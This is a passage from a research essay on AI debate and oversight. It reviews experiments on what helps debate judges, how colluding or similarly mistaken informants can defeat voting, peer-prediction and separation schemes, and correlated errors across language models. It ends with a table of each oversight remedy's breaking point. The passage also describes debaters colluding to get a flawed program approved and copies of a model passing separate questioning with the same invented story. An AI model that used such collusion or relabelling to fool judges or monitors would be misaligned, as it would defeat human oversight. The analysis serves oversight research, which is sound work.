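In the hidden-story experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges did worst with arguments alone and best with quotations alone. Debaters limited to quotations can't state which claims they dispute, so this result is evidence against the idea that judges gain mainly from patterns of dispute. But those debaters could still answer one quotation with another, and the judge might have learned something from which quotations they chose, as the listener does from the weekday reports.

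Results on the number of rounds suggest the same conclusion. AI judges did best after only one or two rounds, even though the debaters wrote their arguments at the same time and couldn't reply to each other until the second. Letting judges ask questions didn't help human judges and made AI judges less accurate, although questions should have made evasions easier to notice.

Concessions are a more likely source of information, since the debaters in Khan and colleagues' study often conceded, revealing that they were defending the wrong answer. But in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges became more accurate even though the debaters couldn't concede or show verified quotations, so neither can explain every gain. Those judges could check the arguments only against their own knowledge, and the less confident ones benefited more.

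So far no experiment has compared objections that have a downside for the critic with objections that don't. But the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 rarely conceded by the end of training, so the judge could learn almost nothing from the mere fact that it objected. Since the judge's verdicts stayed reliable, he must have been using the content of the objections, which he could check.

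In the same study, a weaker judge did better when the solver could reply to the critic. This is the result that best fits the idea that judges learn from how debaters respond to each other. But a reply can also help by showing the judge that an objection is false, for instance when the critic wrongly accuses the solver of misreading the problem. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

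Elasky and colleagues provide the best evidence that a critic can help simply by knowing more. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges scored within three points of the critics, about what they would have scored by adopting the critics' verdicts. These critics chose whether to agree with a solution, so their agreement is informative in the same way as a second independent opinion. But the critics also gave reasons, and the successful judges did their own checking, so the experiment doesn't show how well those judges would have done with only the critics' verdicts.

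The idea that wrong answers are harder to defend also has some support. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, each model was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and the advantage was larger for more persuasive models. Part of this advantage probably arose because a debater with the wrong answer has fewer useful passages to quote. The advantage also seems to depend on having an opponent, since among consultants, who argue unopposed, extra persuasiveness mostly helped those defending wrong answers.

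Models may also argue less well for things they don't believe. The 2025 study by Carro, Mester and colleagues used 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion with no agreed answer. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held, although an AI evaluator rated their arguments for the opposite position more highly, particularly for clarity and relevance. If belief makes a position easier to defend, a debater who sincerely believes something false would have no handicap. Debaters in the hidden-story experiments could read the text, so they usually believed the true answer, and we can't tell from those experiments whether truth or belief made an answer easier to defend.

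The evidence best supports verified quotations as the main reason debate helped AI judges who couldn't read the story. Where the judge could see the whole problem, a better-informed critic and the judge's own checking best explain the results. Patterns of dispute may also help, but no experiment has isolated their effect.

### How to isolate the pattern of disputes

Researchers could test this with the same hidden stories. After each debate, assistants who haven't read the story would list both sides' claims and mark each one as disputed, undisputed or conceded. Judges would see this list without the arguments or quotations. One group would get the real marks, and another the same marks shuffled among the claims. Since both groups would read the same claims, any difference in accuracy would have to come from the pattern. If judges with shuffled marks were right 60% of the time, about 350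 judgements in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%. A third group could read the claims with verified quotations but no marks, to compare the pattern with direct evidence.

The researchers should also test the effect of penalising failed objections. In half of the debates, staff would check a random sample of objections against the story and penalise those that failed. Debaters would need training under each rule, since models trained without the penalty might not respond to it. If judges learn from the pattern of disputes, the real marks should help them more in debates with the penalty.

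As an easier first step, researchers who have kept their transcripts and stories could count how often debaters disputed true claims and how often they disputed false ones, without running new debates. The measured rates would replace the invented figures of 30% and 90%. If the two rates were nearly equal, judges would have had almost nothing to learn from which claims the debaters disputed.

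## Collusion and shared error

When Bob doesn't dispute a false claim, he may have agreed with Alice to keep quiet, or he may believe the claim himself, and the judge can't tell which from his silence. Matching votes, predictions and testimony raise the same difficulty, because dishonest or mistaken informants can give exactly the reports that honest, competent people would give.

### Identical reports from different worlds

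Suppose again that half of the photographs show cats, and that Alice and Bob are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If they are honest, both say "cat" for 34% of the photographs, both say "dog" for another 34%, and they disagree on the rest. Now suppose they agree to say "dog" when they think a photograph shows a cat and "cat" when they think it shows a dog. All these percentages stay the same. A payment rule that depends only on their reports must pay them the same on average, but a judge who believes them will be wrong on 94% of the photographs for which they give the same answer.

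If 70% of the photographs show cats, honest informants say "cat" 62% of the time and reversed informants 38%. But the judge can use this difference only if he knows what share of cats to expect. Otherwise, he cannot distinguish reversed reports on a collection with 70% cats from honest reports on one with 30%.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that no payment rule can always favour honesty if it has no advance knowledge of this kind. Write H₇₀ and R₇₀ for the average payments to honest and reversed informants when 70% of the photographs show cats, and H₃₀ and R₃₀ for the payments when 30% do. Identical reports earn identical payments, so R₇₀ = H₃₀ and R₃₀ = H₇₀. If honesty paid strictly more in both collections, then

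H₇₀ > R₇₀ = H₃₀ > R₃₀ = H₇₀,

which is impossible. In at least one collection, reversing every answer must pay at least as well as honesty.

The argument also works with more than two answers. Informants might report cats as dogs, dogs as rabbits and rabbits as cats. Repeating any such relabelling often enough restores the original names, so the chain of inequalities still returns to where it started. Asking informants for predictions as well doesn't help, because they can relabel those too.

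The judge can break the tie with a little outside information:

- He may know the mix. If he knows that 70% of the photographs show cats, he can tell 62% from 38%. Knowing that exactly half do would not help.
- He may trust one informant. If he knows that Carol is honest and right 80% of the time, she will agree with an honest Alice on 68% of photographs and with a reversed Alice on 32%. Whichever result is more common after 25 photographs will be the right guide 97% of the time.
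- He may check a few answers. Where Alice and Bob agree, they are right 94% of the time if honest and 6% if reversed, so one check shifts the odds by 16 to 1 and two by 256 to 1.

Two checks are enough only because the judge is choosing between two explanations. If Alice and Bob reversed their answers only for photographs taken at night, they could pass any number of checks on daytime photographs.

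Kong and Schoenebeck designed a payment rule that leaves deliberate relabelling, in which informants all swap their answers in the same way, as the main remaining danger. Under the rule, informants earn more individually by agreeing with others, but the group's total pay depends on disagreement. Colluders who know one another's plans will agree more to raise their own pay, which lowers the total. Honesty therefore pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for relabellings, which pay the same. Kong and Schoenebeck think relabelling is unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination.

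A relabelling can also happen by accident. Suppose a group of birdwatchers all learned from a field guide that swaps the names of two gulls. They will report exactly what competent birdwatchers would report if the two species were swapped. Paying them to be honest won't correct the error, because they already report what they believe.

### Four ways to agree on something false

Informants who know the truth can make an *explicit agreement* to report something else, as Susanna's elders did and the engineers who both wanted a large bridge could have done. The judge can keep them apart, ask about something they didn't plan for, or give one of them a reason to break the agreement.

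They can also follow a *tacit shared rule* without talking. Some players in the Halloween experiment settled on gummy bears this way, and essay graders might all grade by length. Separating them does not prevent this. But they know the truth or could find it out, so occasional checks can make reporting the truth worthwhile.

*Copying after discussion* is different because the informants may have started with independent opinions. A judge who recorded their first answers still has that evidence.

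Informants who learned an error from the same source are sincere, and they have no earlier, more accurate answer for the judge to recover. To detect the error, the judge needs outside evidence or an informant who learned about the subject in some other way.

### Unanimity after a second look

In Shu's experiment with seven AI models, unanimity rose sharply after the models saw one another's verdicts on pieces of code, while accuracy barely changed. It would be natural to conclude that the models copied one another. To test this, Shu repeated the second round with less information, and compared the results on 280 pieces of code:

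| What the models saw before judging again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First verdicts, for comparison | 43% |
| Nothing new, only an instruction to look again carefully | 84% |
| Invented verdicts chosen at random | 78% |
| The other models' real verdicts, without reasons | about 90% |
| The other models' real verdicts, with reasons | about 94% |

About four-fifths of the rise therefore occurred without any contact between the models. The displayed verdicts did affect how the models changed their answers, since about 90% of the changes were towards the displayed majority even when the verdicts were random. A judge who wants to know how much the models disagree should use their first answers, because merely asking them to reconsider removes most of the disagreement.

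It is less clear how much useful information disappears. On the 291 pieces that Shu could follow through every round, the majority was wrong 24 times at first, and at least one model dissented in 16 of those cases. After three rounds of discussion it was wrong 22 times, always unanimously. But dissent had been a weak warning on these pieces, since the first majority was wrong on 9% of the split verdicts and 7% of the unanimous ones. Close votes were more informative. Among all 600 pieces, the majority was right on 65% of the four-to-three splits and 86% of the others. Most of those close cases are missing from the 291 pieces because a model failed to give a readable verdict, so the 291 probably understate the loss.

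Unanimous answers can be unreliable even without discussion. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) asked two small models 300 questions that require combining several facts. Each model answered every question three times, with some randomness in its output. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all three times on 127 questions, and was right on only 52% of them. Ministral 3 8B did so on 98 questions, and was right on 74% of them.

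Agreement was still a good sign, because when all three answers differed, the vote was right less than 20% of the time. But all three answers came from one model, so they could easily repeat its mistakes. A debate between two copies of the model didn't help on the unanimous questions, where accuracy was 51% for Llama and 70% for Ministral. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, also found that debate on mathematics problems generally brought models' answers closer together, though not always to the correct one, both for copies of one model and for pairs of different models.

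### Mistakes that language models share

Using models from different companies may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another set of 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size.

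Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right, so a fair measure has to subtract that agreement. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. A standard measure of similarity is

(observed rate − expected rate) / (1 − expected rate).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, they would score 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models give and the probability they assign to each option. It compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

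Goel and colleagues also found that models give higher marks to other models that make mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

Studies from 2026 measure how much this reduces the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

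*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ),

where *k* is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. For these nine models the result is 2.2. Adding any number of similar models could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

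This explanation is less plausible for law questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick the correct answer.

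Even the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are each wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions, and then no way of choosing among their answers could be right more than 75% of the time. But with the same figures, at least one of them could be right on every question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including the leading ones of mid-2026, all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. However, the 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

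Choosing models from different families gives limited protection against shared error. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims by reading models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. Much of this overlap comes from the models' individual error rates, which choosing different families doesn't necessarily improve. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how similarly models behave, because their company and architecture are weak guides to whether they will fail independently.

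The judge can detect some shared errors without knowing any answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. In tests of the models' written answers, this method exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It misses the error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their reports are then consistent because they have swapped the two answers, just as Alice and Bob swapped cats and dogs.

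### What opposed rewards do for debate

Debate gives some protection against deliberate agreements. If one debater's gain is always the other's loss, no deal can benefit both. If Alice asks Bob to ignore her false claim, she is asking him to accept a worse result. Taking turns to win wouldn't help either, because their combined reward over many debates stays the same. But this assumes they care only about winning. If both want the judge to approve a flawed computer program, for example, Bob may be willing to lose the debate to get it approved.

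Opposed rewards can't make Bob expose a mistake he doesn't recognise. In the earlier model of a debate, he disputed 30% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so his silence favoured a claim by 7 to 1. Suppose that half of Alice's false claims come from a misconception he shares, and that he disputes these only as often as true claims. He then disputes 60% of false claims overall, and his silence favours a claim by only 1.75 to 1. A judge who started at even odds should be 64% sure of an undisputed claim, but one who doesn't know about the shared misconception will be 88% sure.

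This is a particular concern when the debaters are copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model on forecasting questions. By the formula above, ten copies provide about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

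Assigning opposite sides helps a little, because one copy has to look for evidence against an answer that both believe. It may find a passage that neither would otherwise have mentioned, which the judge can then read. This may be why debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo worked well on hidden stories, where the text usually contained the evidence that settled the question. If both copies misunderstand the subject, there may be no such passage to find.

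### What each remedy assumes

The table sets out what the main mechanisms and remedies depend on, and what defeats them:

| Mechanism | Assumption | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Informants mostly do better than chance, and their errors are largely independent | More than half share a mistake |
| Bayesian truth serum | Some people know better and expect the majority to be wrong | Nobody knows better, or everyone relabels |
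| Peer prediction | Informants have nothing easier than the truth to agree on | They all report an irrelevant feature |
| Separation | Informants can't communicate during questioning | They rehearsed the answer, or think alike |
| Random questions | Any false story will produce errors or contradictions that the judge can recognise | The false story is consistent, or informants learn the questions in advance |
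| Diverse informants | Different backgrounds lead to different mistakes | They learned from the same sources |
| Opposed rewards | Debaters care only about winning and can find each other's mistakes | They share a blind spot or an interest in the decision |
| Spot checks | The judge can verify a random sample | Answers he can't check are less reliable than those he can |
| Payments that tolerate adversaries | Adversaries are a small minority | The adversaries are too numerous, or the honest majority is mistaken |

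Questioning witnesses separately may work less well on copies of a language model than on people. Two copies asked Daniel's question might invent the same tree without planning to. If they did so 70% of the time, they would differ on only 30% of such questions, not much more than the 19% assumed for honest witnesses.

Random questions are more powerful when the judge can check the answers as well as compare them. In the clause–variable test, even provers who sincerely believed in a wrong setting would fail, because the judge can see when a clause is not met. The test therefore protects against shared error, but not against provers who can talk to each other during questioning.

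Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, designed payments for a crowd in which a minority wants to sabotage the results. These adversaries can see one another's signals and coordinate on any reports, while everyone else wants to earn as much as possible. The judge pays each informant according to how closely her reports are related to a summary of the others' reports. As in correlated agreement, he measures this relation by the sum of the positive entries of Δ, which he estimates with statistical methods that resist corrupted data. The adversaries' influence is easier to detect because they control every answer from a few informants rather than a few answers from everyone. With enough informants and tasks, honesty earns almost as much as any other strategy could, whatever the adversaries do.

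The size of the minority matters a lot. One theorem that Schoenebeck and colleagues rely on allows corruption in at most one batch of data in 900. The payments also can't correct a mistake that the honest majority shares, and they don't rule out relabelling.

A judge who can check some items can cope with saboteurs without paying for agreement. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who uses workers' ratings to select good items. A fixed but unknown group of workers is reliable, and the rest may rate items however they like. By evaluating a small number of items personally, the manager can find almost all the good ones while letting in few bad ones. The work this takes doesn't grow with the number of workers and items.

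Spot checks are also the most direct way to measure shared error, provided that the judge includes answers on which everyone agrees and not only disputed ones. If he checks 300 randomly chosen unanimous answers and finds no mistakes, he can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such answers are wrong. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of questions he sampled from, and the questions he can't check may be the ones on which his informants all learned the same mistake.
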